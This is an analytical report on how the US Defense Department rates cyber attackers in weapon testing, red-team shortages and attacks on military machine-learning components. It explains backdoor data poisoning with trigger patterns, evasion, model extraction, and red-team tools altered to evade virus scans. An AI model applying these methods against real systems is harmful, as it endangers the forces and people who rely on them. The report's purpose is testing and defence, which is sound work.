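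Whether handing over credentials is the sort of unfairness the officials had in mind depends on what the test is meant to find out. Giving the red team a password spoils a test of whether a brigade can keep intruders out, but it only saves time in a test of whether the brigade can notice an intruder and carry on fighting. The recommendation reported by FCW, that the department should "assume breach" and work on containing attackers who get in, also focuses on what happens after a break-in.

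Gilmore also specified that red teams should begin with attacks that are hard to detect and move on to ones that are easy to detect. Suppose a team first steals data slowly through an authorised account, then installs known malware, and finally scans the whole network as noisily as it can. If the brigade notices only the scan, it still gets credit for that, and testers learn roughly where its ability to detect attacks begins. Starting with the scan would put the defenders on alert and make their later performance look better than it was.

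The strongest reason for keeping the advanced attacker is that an enemy would not send weaker hackers to suit a brigade's staffing. The Director's rules also bring the organisations that defend the wider network into the test, so the brigade does not face the attack alone. The rating describes how well the unit can fight with the system under attack. It does not grade the soldiers, although Gilmore's memorandum puts the operators' training, behaviour and passwords within the scope of every test.

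This defence works only if the outside defenders really take part. If the regional cyber centre sends nobody, or sends a team that has never seen the system, a poor result partly reflects the centre's performance. The test report should then record the missing defenders as a limitation. Replacing the advanced attacker with a moderate one would hide the shortage of defenders without fixing it.

### Can a system earn a survivable rating?

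Considerable evidence supports the claim that a survivable rating is almost out of reach. DOT&E has reported that cyber threats and vulnerabilities were repeatedly a major reason for finding systems not survivable. Aviation Week's *Pentagon* lists well-known aircraft that testers found not survivable against relevant cyber threats, including the F-35 and F/A-18E/F fighters, the KC-46 tanker and the E-2D radar plane. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (November 2022), a set of Pentagon slides, describes such findings as routine.

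None of this shows that the advanced threat level is to blame. A system that falls to a simple attack would also fail against a limited attacker. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyber attacks delivered by radio could seriously disrupt missions. The 2022 slides offer another explanation, which is that programmes historically did not analyse cyber threats the way they analysed other threats, and did not set cyber performance requirements. A system that was not designed to keep working under cyber attack will probably do badly at any threat level.

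DOT&E also found that red teams had difficulty degrading critical missions when well-trained people actively defended the network and the network used "zero trust" methods, which keep checking users and devices after they log in. This is some evidence that good defence works, but it concerns defended missions and networks in general, so it doesn't establish that any particular weapon earned a survivable rating. The red teams may also have been weaker than a real foreign service.

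A system can also be survivable without keeping every advanced attacker out, which would be almost impossible. Manual 5000.99 divides survivability into preventing an attack, mitigating its effects and recovering from it. If a brigade lost a server to an advanced attacker but switched to a backup and completed its mission, testers would have evidence in favour of survivability.

Counting the ratings by the level of attacker needed to cause each failure would do much to settle the dispute. If most failures required advanced methods, the acquisition officials would be right that the threat level drives the ratings, but easing the level would change very little if simple methods were usually enough. The results on radio attacks and the lack of requirements make it more likely that most failures took only simple methods.

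The Director's office also has reason to resist a lower level because a "survivable" rating against a moderate attacker could lead a commander to rely on the system in a war against an advanced attacker. *Cyber Assessments*, in DOT&E's fiscal 2019 annual report, warned about the consequences for troops and network owners of assessments that lack a fully representative threat.

### When the requirement names a weaker attacker

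The objection about fairness is stronger from a programme manager or a contractor. If the sponsor chose an adversary threat tier below advanced, engineers design for that weaker attacker and the contractor prices the work accordingly, years before a red team portrays a stronger one.

Imagine that the requirements for a new radio name tier 3, a moderate attacker. The contractor encrypts the radio's traffic and protects its software against customised malware, but does nothing about an attacker who can rewrite the firmware. What an adversarial assessment then shows about the radio depends on how the red team succeeds:

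| What the red team needs to disrupt the mission | The contractor's requirement (tier 3) | The Director's judgement (advanced threat) |
|---|---|---|
| A method available to a moderate attacker | Evidence that the radio does not meet it | Evidence against survivability |
| A method that only an advanced attacker could use | No evidence of a failure | Evidence against survivability |
| The team tries both kinds and fails | No evidence of a failure | Evidence for survivability |

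If only an advanced method works against the radio, the contractor can have delivered what the contract required and the programme office can have met its requirement, yet the Director can still tell Congress that the radio is not survivable. The government will then probably have to pay for the redesign. Readers of the test report need the difficulty grade for each technique to distinguish this case from a failure to meet the requirement, because the red team succeeds in both.

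The Director's office has long held that meeting requirements is not enough. Its fiscal 2016 annual report gives the example of the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. The aircraft's key requirements covered reliability, radios, self-protection and the number of sonobuoys and torpedoes it could carry, but not whether it could find a submarine. The Director's office and the Navy's testers examined that anyway. Conversely, the office judged the Virginia-class submarine effective and suitable even though it missed two of its key thresholds, because it did at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission area.

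The closest precedent for testing against a stronger attacker than the requirement specifies is the testing of the armoured Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles that the Pentagon bought in a hurry for Iraq and Afghanistan. The programme office planned to test them only against explosions of the size specified in the requirement, but known bombs in both countries were larger. The Director's office insisted on larger explosions, which exposed significant vulnerabilities and showed that some versions protected their crews much better than others as the bombs grew. It reported the results to commanders despite resistance from the Army. The programme office then changed the design, and the Director's office believes the changes to equipment and tactics probably saved lives.

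The comparison supports the Director's general position, but the evidence about the threat was much better for the vehicles. Investigators could examine a crater and estimate the size of the bomb. For cyber attacks, the Director's office relies on intelligence about what an adversary could do, much of it secret. A contractor who learns late in the programme that the test should have portrayed an advanced attacker may have no way to check the claim. The vehicle tests also used a range of explosions, so buyers could see how each version's protection varied with the explosion. Buyers would learn less from a cyber test if they saw only the result against an advanced attacker.

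The mismatch can also make a test too weak. A nuclear command system's requirements might name the Joint Staff's "extreme" tier. A planner who then takes the Director's "advanced" to mean tier 4, rather than the top of the four-level scale, would test the system against a weaker attacker than its designers had to plan for.

Part of the problem is that different offices write the rules for requirements and for testing. According to another June 2021 briefing for the industry association, this one on the survivability endorsement, the department updated about 20 instructions in 2020 without meaningful coordination (NDIA, 2021).

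Manual 5000.99 is meant to bring testers in earlier. Each programme must set up a working group that includes representatives of the operational test agency and helps to shape the requirements, the request for proposals and the contract. The group also helps to assess the risks to the mission, and the programme must update this assessment at every acquisition decision as the threat changes. The manual suggests that contracts should give the government access to design details and source code, and should state the contractor's responsibility for fixing vulnerabilities.

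If this works, the radio's programme office will find out about the advanced attacker before it signs the contract. It can then pay for protection against firmware attacks, or keep the tier 3 requirement and accept that the Director may report the radio as not survivable. The manual is of little help for systems whose contracts are already years old. For those systems, test reports would be most useful if they distinguished failures that a moderate attacker could have caused from those that needed an advanced one.

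## Can the red teams portray an advanced nation-state?

Red teams cannot routinely portray an advanced nation-state, although an advanced threat is appropriate for every system under the Director's guidance. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* found that the teams often lacked the tools, time and other resources of the adversaries they had to imitate. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still called for more resources so that the teams could attack more skilfully and take on more work.

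Both reports also found that red teams were having more trouble getting into military networks and staying there. Better defences explain part of this. At several headquarters in fiscal 2024, defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its objectives, though teams that got past the outer defences generally succeeded. But the red teams had also lost many of their experienced operators over the previous few years, and the Director's office expected them to take many more years to recover. Weaker attackers and stronger defenders both lower a red team's success rate, so a falling rate is poor evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would do.

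Most of these findings come from the Cyber Assessment Program, in which the Director's office sends red teams against the live networks and exercises of the services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations). These assessments are separate from the tests of new weapons, but the same small pool of red teams does both, and in fiscal 2019 the office reported on the weapon tests directly.

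### A widening gap

In fiscal 2018 DOT&E described a gap between the red teams and advanced attackers, much of it caused by overwork. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, the team that attacks the vehicle in the model plan, took part in more than 200 events that year, roughly four a week. It usually met its objectives for portraying the threat, but it increasingly needed extra time. Some assessments had no red team because none was available. The best operators were leaving for commercial jobs that paid more or involved less travel, and those who stayed had little time or money to develop new tools.

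DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reports that several red teams imitated adversaries' malware and tactics well, but most operated only at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely operate as an advanced nation-state. DOT&E monitored more than 60 cyber tests across 36 acquisition programmes that year, and in most of the tests the attacks were significantly more limited than an advanced adversary's would have been. The Director's 2018 guidance had therefore set a standard that the available teams could not meet.

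Certification did not prevent the decline. The office listed eight NSA-certified teams among those involved in its tests and assessments in fiscal 2019, but reported that the skills of several certified teams had deteriorated so far that it could no longer use them effectively. The department had only about ten accredited teams at the time, so losing even two or three would have been serious.

Testers were also still developing tools for connections that do not use internet protocols, such as the data links inside aircraft and Link 16, a radio network for sharing tactical information. An attack through such a connection can physically damage a vehicle or its equipment. The shortage of tools therefore probably mattered more for weapons than for office networks.

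For fiscal 2021, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* compared intelligence reports on advanced attackers with what US red teams could imitate. The most frequent shortcomings were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak tactics, unrealistic rules of engagement, and no planning of a campaign from start to finish. Better software would fix only some of these, because even a team with an excellent exploit can't imitate a patient intelligence service if it has to leave after two weeks.

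A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 called the gap "large" and attributed it to persistent shortages of people and resources. Private companies were offering experienced operators high salaries and remote work. The new Space Force and a new family of systems for US Cyber Command also needed the same kind of expert.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because operators with the skill to copy a technique may not be allowed to read about it. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E reported that high security classifications kept most assessment teams from fully understanding what advanced adversaries could do.

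Meanwhile, demand for the teams has grown. The assessment programme carried out 33 activities under pandemic restrictions in fiscal 2020 and more than 70 in fiscal 2025.

### What simple tools did to weapons

The best-known examples of red teams breaking into weapons come from GAO's 2018 report on weapon cybersecurity. GAO reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all major programmes in operational testing had vulnerabilities that could endanger their missions. Testers often exploited these vulnerabilities with fairly simple tools and techniques.

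In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. In another, a team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged, so testers could look it up on the internet. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue, and another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

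Some systems did badly before the red team attempted a real attack. Scanning one system shut down parts of it, and testers had to stop another test for safety reasons after a scan. When one team rebooted a system to imitate a denial-of-service attack, the operators didn't suspect an intruder, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

Programme officials told GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. Testers get help that an outsider lacks, but an attacker can try a default password without that help.

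The programmes were also slow to fix what testers found. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from the previous assessment by the time it was assessed again. The testers could then succeed by exploiting the old vulnerabilities, so the later test would show little about how well the system resisted more difficult attacks.

GAO returned to the subject in March 2021 and found that the department had improved its access to expertise and was doing more cyber testing. But three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had awarded them without any cybersecurity requirements, so more testing was likely to keep finding problems that the contracts had not required contractors to prevent.

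DOT&E's findings on live networks agree with GAO's. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E reported that low-capability techniques still too often put missions at risk. It also analyzed four years of exercises and found that red teams preferred using stolen credentials to exploiting software flaws, partly because a valid login is less likely to attract attention.

### What a result proves

A weak red team can still prove that a system is vulnerable to advanced attackers. An advanced attacker has all the techniques of a limited one and more, so any attack that works for the limited attacker would also work for the advanced one. GAO's two-person team could therefore show that its target was vulnerable without resembling a foreign intelligence service.

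This reasoning assumes that the stronger attacker can get whatever access and information the testers gave the red team, a reasonable assumption about an intelligence service with months to prepare.

Surviving a limited attack, however, does not show that a system would survive an advanced one, because the test has not tried the techniques that only an advanced attacker has. It does not even prove that the system can withstand every limited attacker, because a team with two weeks will try only some of the techniques available at that level.

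The shortage of advanced red teams therefore makes findings of survivability less reliable, though findings of vulnerability remain sound. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E reported that red teams at two or more commands could not penetrate or move around the headquarters networks even when testers gave them access. The office also said that defences had improved against low- and mid-level threats, but that it had limited data on whether missions could continue under attack by an advanced adversary.

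In its summary ratings, DOT&E judged six of twelve systems survivable in fiscal 2025, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of progress, because twelve is a small number and the ratings also cover threats such as missiles. Without knowing the level that each red team reached, a reader cannot tell whether the systems improved or the cyber attacks were easy.

An "adequate" test did not necessarily include an advanced attacker either. For fiscal 2016 to 2023, DOT&E's *Executive Summary* reported that 167 of 252 evaluations were based on adequate testing. That period includes fiscal 2019, when most cyber tests portrayed a threat well below the advanced level. DOT&E does sometimes mark a test down for this. In fiscal 2024, its reasons for rating testing inadequate or partly adequate included missing threats, including cyber threats. But DOT&E judges the whole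 programme of testing, so good flight or gunnery trials may outweigh a limited cyber attack.

### Stating the level reached

A test report can avoid most of this confusion by comparing the attacker in the plan with the one that the red team actually portrayed. Imagine a coastal radar whose test plan promises an advanced threat:

| Aspect of the attack | Test plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the network | Six weeks | Nine days |
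| Tools | Custom exploits for the radar's firmware | Public tools and one piece of customised malware |
| Expertise | Red team plus a former radar engineer | Red team only |
| Access posture | Outsider and insider | Insider only |
| Permitted effects | False targets on every display | False targets on one training display |

The red team takes over a maintenance server with a default password, but never reaches the computer that processes the radar's signals. The unit tracks aircraft throughout.

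A report that said "the radar survived an advanced cyber threat" would describe the plan and not the test. A more accurate finding would be:

The plan called for an advanced threat, but the red team reached only a moderate level. Starting as an insider, it had nine days on the network and took over a maintenance server with a low-difficulty technique. It did not reach the signal processor, and the unit completed its mission. The test is evidence of survivability against a moderate insider with a similar amount of time, but not against attacks on the firmware or an attacker who stays on the network for months.

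The default password is still a problem at every threat level. If the red team had been able to shut down the radar from that server, the report could have said the radar was not survivable against an advanced threat, even though no advanced team had taken part.

The statement about time is especially useful for comparing tests. If a second team spends six weeks on the radar and gets into the signal processor on day 30, the first result was still accurate, because the second team portrayed a more patient attacker.

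### Longer operations

Since at least fiscal 2018, the Director's office has used long-running operations on live networks, which it calls persistent cyber operations. Once inside a network, a team tries to gain higher privileges and moves quietly from one part to another. It can then wait for an exercise before causing any damage, or pass its access to the team playing the enemy in that exercise.

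In fiscal 2021, DOT&E paid for persistent operations at six commands, but it admitted that a shortage of planners and operators had made the operations more "part-time" than persistent. By fiscal 2023, three red teams were supporting seven commands. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year describes an operation of about six months in which all three teams worked in several parts of the world against targets based on real intelligence.

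In fiscal 2025 the teams concentrated on the networks that connect commands, according to DOT&E. They used access gained at one command to prepare attacks on others. This is more realistic, because a foreign attacker would not limit itself to one command. It also lets one operation support several exercises.

The operations are still less severe than a real campaign. Red teams report critical findings immediately, whereas a foreign intelligence service would keep them secret. Immediate reporting is right on a live network, but it means defenders may close the best way in before the exercise begins.

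Persistent operations are also less useful for testing a new weapon than for testing an established network, because there may be no system for a red team to occupy outside the booked test dates. With permission, a team could spend that time studying the programme's documents or a contractor's network, but that would require planning long before the adversarial assessment.

### Shared specialists and automation

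The Advanced Cyber Operations team has been more directly useful in weapon tests. It brings together experts from red teams, national laboratories, universities and industry, and lends them to teams that lack a particular skill. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E used it in cybersecurity testing of the F-35 and F-22 fighters and the Ground-Based Strategic Deterrent, a new nuclear missile. Sharing these experts makes sense because each service would struggle to recruit its own. But demand for the team almost doubled in fiscal 2024, and an expert working on one test is not available for another.

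DOT&E has also tried to make each operator more productive. In fiscal 2024 it introduced a tool that automatically records a red team's actions and maps the attack, work that operators had done by hand. The office estimated that the tool halved that workload. This gives operators more time to attack, and should also make it easier to report exactly what they did.

Other tools are meant to make the red teams more realistic. Defenders may catch a red team because they recognise its software, which would not help them against a foreign service that uses different software. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E supported the development of a way to change the signatures of red-team tools so that they could evade virus scans. By fiscal 2025, it was also working on AI-enhanced tools for the teams, while attackers were adopting AI agents.

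In fiscal 2024 DOT&E also recommended routinely letting red teams start inside the network, which extends Gilmore's 2016 advice about supplying credentials. This may be the cheapest remedy, but it doesn't give the team an advanced attacker's tools, and testers have to report that they skipped the break-in.

### The 2025 staff cuts

In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support, and said the reorganisation would remove redundant work.

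The order affected DOT&E, which pays for much of the red teams' assessment work, helps them acquire tools and checks whether test plans portray a strong enough attacker. It did not directly remove any red-team operators, who belong to the services and defence agencies. DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans in fiscal 2025. With about half the staff, it will probably have less time to notice when a test is meant to portray an advanced threat but has only two weeks and a moderate team.

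So far, the published figures have declined but not collapsed. The assessment programme listed 78 activities for fiscal 2024 and 72 for fiscal 2025, and the number of persistent operations fell from eight to six. But only the last four months of fiscal 2025 came after the order, so the fiscal 2026 figures will be a better guide to its effect.

The office also reviewed which programmes it oversees, and had 173 systems on its list at the end of September 2025. It based the review on cost, the interest of Congress or the department, and military importance, so the cuts may not explain every removal. The Navy's Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, which fires anti-ship missiles, left operational-test oversight in July 2025. The Navy plans to finish operational testing in fiscal 2027, but the Director's office will no longer assess whether the system can survive a cyber attack.

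## How are attackers of machine-learning components described, and has the Pentagon given them levels?

No public Pentagon document appears to give a threat level to any attack on a machine-learning component. The Defense Department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems lists attacks that testers must include, and its 2026 manual on developmental cyber testing names some too, but neither ranks the attackers. Researchers in machine-learning security describe attackers by their goals, their knowledge of the model and what they control, rather than by level.

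### Goals, knowledge and control

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a detailed version of this description in March 2025, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report separates predictive AI, which labels or estimates things, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The predictive half applies to components such as an image classifier that labels vehicles in a drone's video.

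An attacker of a predictive model can have three kinds of goal. An attack on availability stops people getting timely, reliable answers from the model. An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker, such as labelling a tank a lorry. An attack on privacy reveals something about the training data or the model itself. Model extraction counts as a privacy attack in this scheme, although traditional security specialists would call it a breach of confidentiality.

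An attacker's knowledge of a machine-learning system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know the model's design but not its weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

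Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interfaces that ordinary users have. They value white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Their view of black-box attacks fits a commercial service that anyone can query over the internet better than it fits a weapon, since outsiders can't normally send pictures to a drone's classifier and read the labels. An attacker might have to capture a drone first.

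The taxonomy also lists six capabilities, five of which are things an attacker can do:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that use it | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training samples | Data poisoning | Add pictures of tanks labelled as lorries |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Model poisoning | Replace the weights file |
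| Testing data control | Change the inputs that reach the finished model | Evasion, backdoor poisoning | Paint a pattern on a tank's roof |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or a library it uses | Some backdoor attacks | Tamper with an open-source library |
| Query access | Submit inputs and receive answers | Model extraction, black-box evasion | Show pictures to a captured drone and record the labels |

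The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can add pictures to the training set but can't choose their labels. "Testing data" is also a confusing name. It means whatever data the model receives once it is in use, not data from operational testing.

Some attacks need two capabilities. In backdoor poisoning, for example, an attacker might have to reach the training data and then, perhaps years later, the battlefield. The attacker first adds training pictures of tanks that carry a yellow square and are labelled "lorry", so the model learns to associate the square with lorries. The attacker later paints a yellow square on a real tank so that the model will classify it as a lorry. The classifier works normally without the square, so ordinary tests may not reveal the problem.

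The taxonomy doesn't describe how the attacker got any of this control. Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks on the computers that host a model as a matter for traditional cybersecurity. An attacker with "model control" could be a foreign intelligence service that spent a year inside a contractor's network, or a technician who had the weights file on a memory stick.

### Recorded incidents

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, fills part of this gap with a public catalogue called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's better-known catalogue of hackers' methods, and sorts techniques by the step of an attack they serve, such as scouting, gaining access or causing harm. ATLAS also includes case studies that go through an attack in order and show how the attacker reached the position that the taxonomy lists as necessary.

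Two people in China defeated the face-recognition login of a government tax system using cheap modified phones, photographs bought online, and software that turned the photographs into video. They did not need to know how the model worked. Most of what they used was for sale, which suggests a limited attacker more than an advanced one, even though the target was a government system.

ATLAS is a public catalogue that mixes real incidents with exercises by researchers, and it includes only cases that somebody chose to report. Armies have reasons to keep attacks on their own systems secret. ATLAS is therefore good evidence that a kind of attack is possible, but poor evidence of how common it is.

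### Comparison with the four threat levels

The two descriptions overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests:

| Aspect of the attacker | Nascent to advanced | Machine-learning taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Public facts at the bottom, detailed technical study at the top | Black-box, gray-box or white-box |
| Resources | Public tools lower down, custom tools and several intelligence sources higher up | Not rated |
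| Skill | Implied by the tools and the planning | Not rated |
| Access | Described separately, by the access posture | Central: what the attacker controls |
| Time | Long operations appear only at the advanced level | Whether the attack comes during training or after deployment |
| Goal | Left out | Availability, integrity or privacy |

The two descriptions match most closely on the attacker's knowledge of the target. Against a secret model, a nascent attacker would be close to black-box, while an advanced attacker might get close to white-box. Stealing a secret model's design usually takes money, specialists and time, so resources matter in both descriptions too, although the taxonomy does not rate them.

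Even here, an attacker's level can fail to match what the attacker knows, because developers increasingly start from a model that someone else has trained and adjust it with their own data. If the drone's developer started from a model with public weights, a nascent attacker could download the same weights and begin with most of the knowledge that GAO's definitions associate with an advanced attacker. The attacker would have that knowledge because of the programme's choice of starting model.

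Access causes a bigger mismatch. A contractor's employee who draws boxes around vehicles in training pictures and labels them could mislabel a few hundred tanks with no hacking skill, no special tools and almost no money. By those measures the employee is a nascent attacker. But very few people have that job, and a foreign intelligence service might need a long operation to get someone into it. Testers will therefore assign different levels to the same act depending on whether they rate the employee's skill or the effort of recruiting the employee.

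The access posture only partly solves this problem, because it covers just the system under test. The employee is an insider at the contractor but may never have touched the drone. A useful test plan would have to state the access posture separately for the training data, the stored model and the fielded system.

Evasion raises a different difficulty. A crew that paints a pattern on its tank's roof to fool a drone's model never enters a network, because the pattern reaches the model through the drone's own camera. GAO's definitions are almost entirely about reaching networks, so they offer little help in placing the crew. Designing a pattern that works from different heights and in poor light may take real expertise, but painting it on takes little skill, so the designer and the painter could be at opposite ends of the scale.

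An advanced attacker may stay in a network for months, but somebody who poisons training data may need access only once, at the right time. A red team that arrives for a two-week test after the developers have finished training cannot poison that version of the model. It can only test for damage already done, ask the testers to simulate the poisoning with a white card, or attack the next round of training.

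A planner who wants a test that others can interpret would have to state both the attacker's level and what the attacker knows and can do. "An advanced threat to the classifier" doesn't specify whether the attacker can alter the training data, query the model or only paint vehicles, and "a black-box attacker with control of the inputs" could be a militia or an intelligence service. A description covering both could be a moderate attacker who has captured one drone, can query its classifier, and has never had access to the training data.

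### What defence documents require

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoD Manual 5000.101. The Director's office wrote it, and it took effect on 9 December 2024 along with Manual 5000.99. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's classifier does. It excludes generative AI, such as a planning assistant built on a language model, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until testers have mature procedures for them.

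For the systems it covers, live-fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Live-fire testing traditionally means firing real munitions at a vehicle or ship to see how well it and its crew survive, but the department now also uses the term for tests against other threats. Testers must also consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible points of attack.

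The list does not specify how much the attacker knows, what the attacker controls or which of the four levels applies. Manual 5000.99 partly fills this gap, because its requirement for validated courses of action also covers these tests. But the requirement helps only if the intelligence agencies have validated a threat to the model. If a threat report covers the drone's radio link but not its classifier, it gives planners no attack on the classifier to copy.

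The definitions in the Department of Defense manual add to the uncertainty. The manual defines "extraction" as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary use of AI, not an attack on a model. It defines "interrogation" as querying an AI system to get information or responses. Both terms appear in a list of attacks, so they probably refer to something like model extraction and hostile probing. But a contractor could cite the glossary to avoid a model-extraction test.

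Under these rules, the programme manager must ensure that testers have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations are supposed to seek contracts that also give testers the trained parameters. This white-box access is right for finding weaknesses, but the results require the same caution as a break-in that relied on a network diagram from the cooperative assessment.

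Test plans must also state when and how often developers train the models, including whether any training takes place during the test. This helps in judging attackers because it shows when they could poison a model's training. If developers retrain a model every month on pictures from the field, an attacker gets a new chance each month, but there is no such chance after training ends if the model never changes after delivery.

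Officials have not settled whether these attacks belong to cyber testing or effectiveness testing. Manual 5000.101 lists the attacks under survivability, but it also treats robustness against adversarial inputs as one measure of a model's performance, alongside accuracy. The classification affects the threat level, because the Director's footnote about an advanced threat is in guidance on cyber testing. If a painted roof counts as camouflage rather than a cyber attack, the footnote may not apply to it.

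In its 2026 manual on developmental cyber testing, the Department of War asks planners to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction. The manual does not name evasion, which would have to come under "other attacks". The group that plans cyber testing should include AI experts where appropriate. Test reports must give a "threat representation level" for the attack scenarios, so a test team that poisoned a model during development would have to report a level without any published guide to which level poisoning represents.

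Guidance written mainly for other systems covers attackers of machine-learning components even less. The Director's February 2025 guidebook has one checklist question on testing artificial intelligence. The Joint Staff's scoring method counts AI as raising a system's cyber dependency, but doesn't use it to rate the system's attackers.

If officials have publicly ranked attacks on models, the ranking is most likely in a more specialised document, either the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) or an online appendix on cyber testing of AI-enabled systems, which CSIAC listed in July 2025 as due that August. Both concern developmental testing, so a ranking in either would not bind the agencies that run operational tests.

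### DARPA's SABER programme

Manual 5000.101 required testers to attack models, although the department did not yet have a practical way to do it on a realistic battlefield. In March 2025, three months after the manual took effect, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced a programme to develop one. Bastian (2025), the programme manager, told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that no operational AI red-teaming existed. The department had no guidelines for certifying or accrediting AI red teams, no test ground for them, no adequate tools, and no established methods for linking the steps of an attack.

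DARPA similarly says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. NIST, by contrast, says that attackers have succeeded under real-world conditions. They can both be right, because fooling a commercial product on a public road is a real attack but does not show that the same method would work on a moving military vehicle with several sensors.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), mainly criticizes earlier research for often assuming that the attacker already has the model's weights and complete control of its inputs. The results therefore give an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. In the field, an attacker has to get the weights first, and a printed pattern has to work despite glare, weather, distance and camera angle.

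SABER's red team therefore starts without access, so it has no database passwords, no back doors in the sensors and no model weights. This is the opposite of the white-box help in Manual 5000.101, and it should produce much better evidence about what a real attacker must do first. DARPA also wanted bidders with experience of gray-box, black-box and "hidden box" methods, the last presumably for attackers who cannot query the model.

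Bastian identifies eight places where a red team could attack, from the scene in front of the sensors to the finished model. The team could change the surroundings so that the system collects misleading training images, tamper with a sensor or its data feed, break into the training database, or alter the model directly. It could also degrade the data reaching the finished model, probe the model for information, or place a trigger or deceptive pattern where the system will see it. For these attacks, it could use a mix of physical objects, attacks designed for AI, ordinary hacking and electronic warfare.

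The SABER team must produce its effect through the AI. The team can hack into a vehicle to steal the weights and use them to design a better deceptive pattern, or change the weights to make the vehicle steer badly. Taking over the steering without touching the AI is out of scope. This rule keeps the results about machine learning, but a real attacker would choose whichever method was easier, so SABER alone can't show how an enemy would probably attack the vehicle.

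Research companies supply and combine the tools, a government red team carries out the attacks, and other teams provide systems they have already developed. In the first of two exercises, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives to a destination. In the second, it tries to make autonomous helicopter-type drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, as a baseline. The exercises include a working process for training or retraining the model, so the red team can try poisoning.

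Bastian scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T is the time needed to produce the effect and C is the cost, both converted to a common scale. The three weights add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA wants R to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

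Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 10 under attack, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.6, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 1 / 0.5, or 2. Now suppose better tools reduce T to 0.3 and C to 0.27, while the vehicle still averages 10 kilometres an hour. R rises to about 2.8, which meets the 40% target although the attack does no more damage than before. (For the drones, the slides give the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, that would lower the score as the attacks improved, so the success rate under attack is probably what DARPA means.)

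Time and cost come close to what a threat level should measure, because they show what an attack requires of the attacker. SABER could therefore provide some of the first realistic data for rating attacks on models on the Pentagon's scale. But DARPA would have to publish the access the team had to gain, and it would have to publish T and C separately, because the combined score cannot distinguish a cheap attack that does moderate damage from an expensive one that does a lot.

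The programme is at an early stage. DARPA's award notice *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a contract of about $4.7 million dated 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA plans a single 24-month phase, and the two exercises take up 18 of those months. If work began in February 2026, the second exercise could not finish before about August 2027. No exercise results appear to be public as of December 2026.

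## What level of attacker can poison training data?

Attackers at every level can poison some training data, because the difficulty depends mostly on where the data come from. In 2023 an attacker with little skill could have poisoned part of a large public collection of web images for $60. Reaching a classified dataset over a network would normally take an advanced attacker. Estimates of the attacker's level are firmer for public data than for secret data, because researchers know much more about the effects of poisoned data than about how an attacker would get it into a weapon programme's dataset.

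### How poisoning works

During training, each example nudges the model's weights towards the answer on its label. Poisoned examples nudge them towards an answer that suits the attacker.

Some attackers want to make the model less accurate overall, for instance by supplying many pictures of tanks with random labels. Neural networks tolerate a lot of random error in training labels, so the attacker probably needs to supply a large share of the data. Developers are also likely to notice when the model does badly on ordinary test pictures.

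A backdoor, like the one that makes a model call a tank with a yellow square on it a "lorry", is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when it sees the trigger. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't counteract the poisoned ones. In an early demonstration, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used a pair of ordinary reading glasses as the trigger. A face-recognition system mistook various people wearing that pair for a person the attacker had chosen, but another pair had no effect. The attacker needed a way to add a few training examples, but no knowledge of the model or the rest of its training data.

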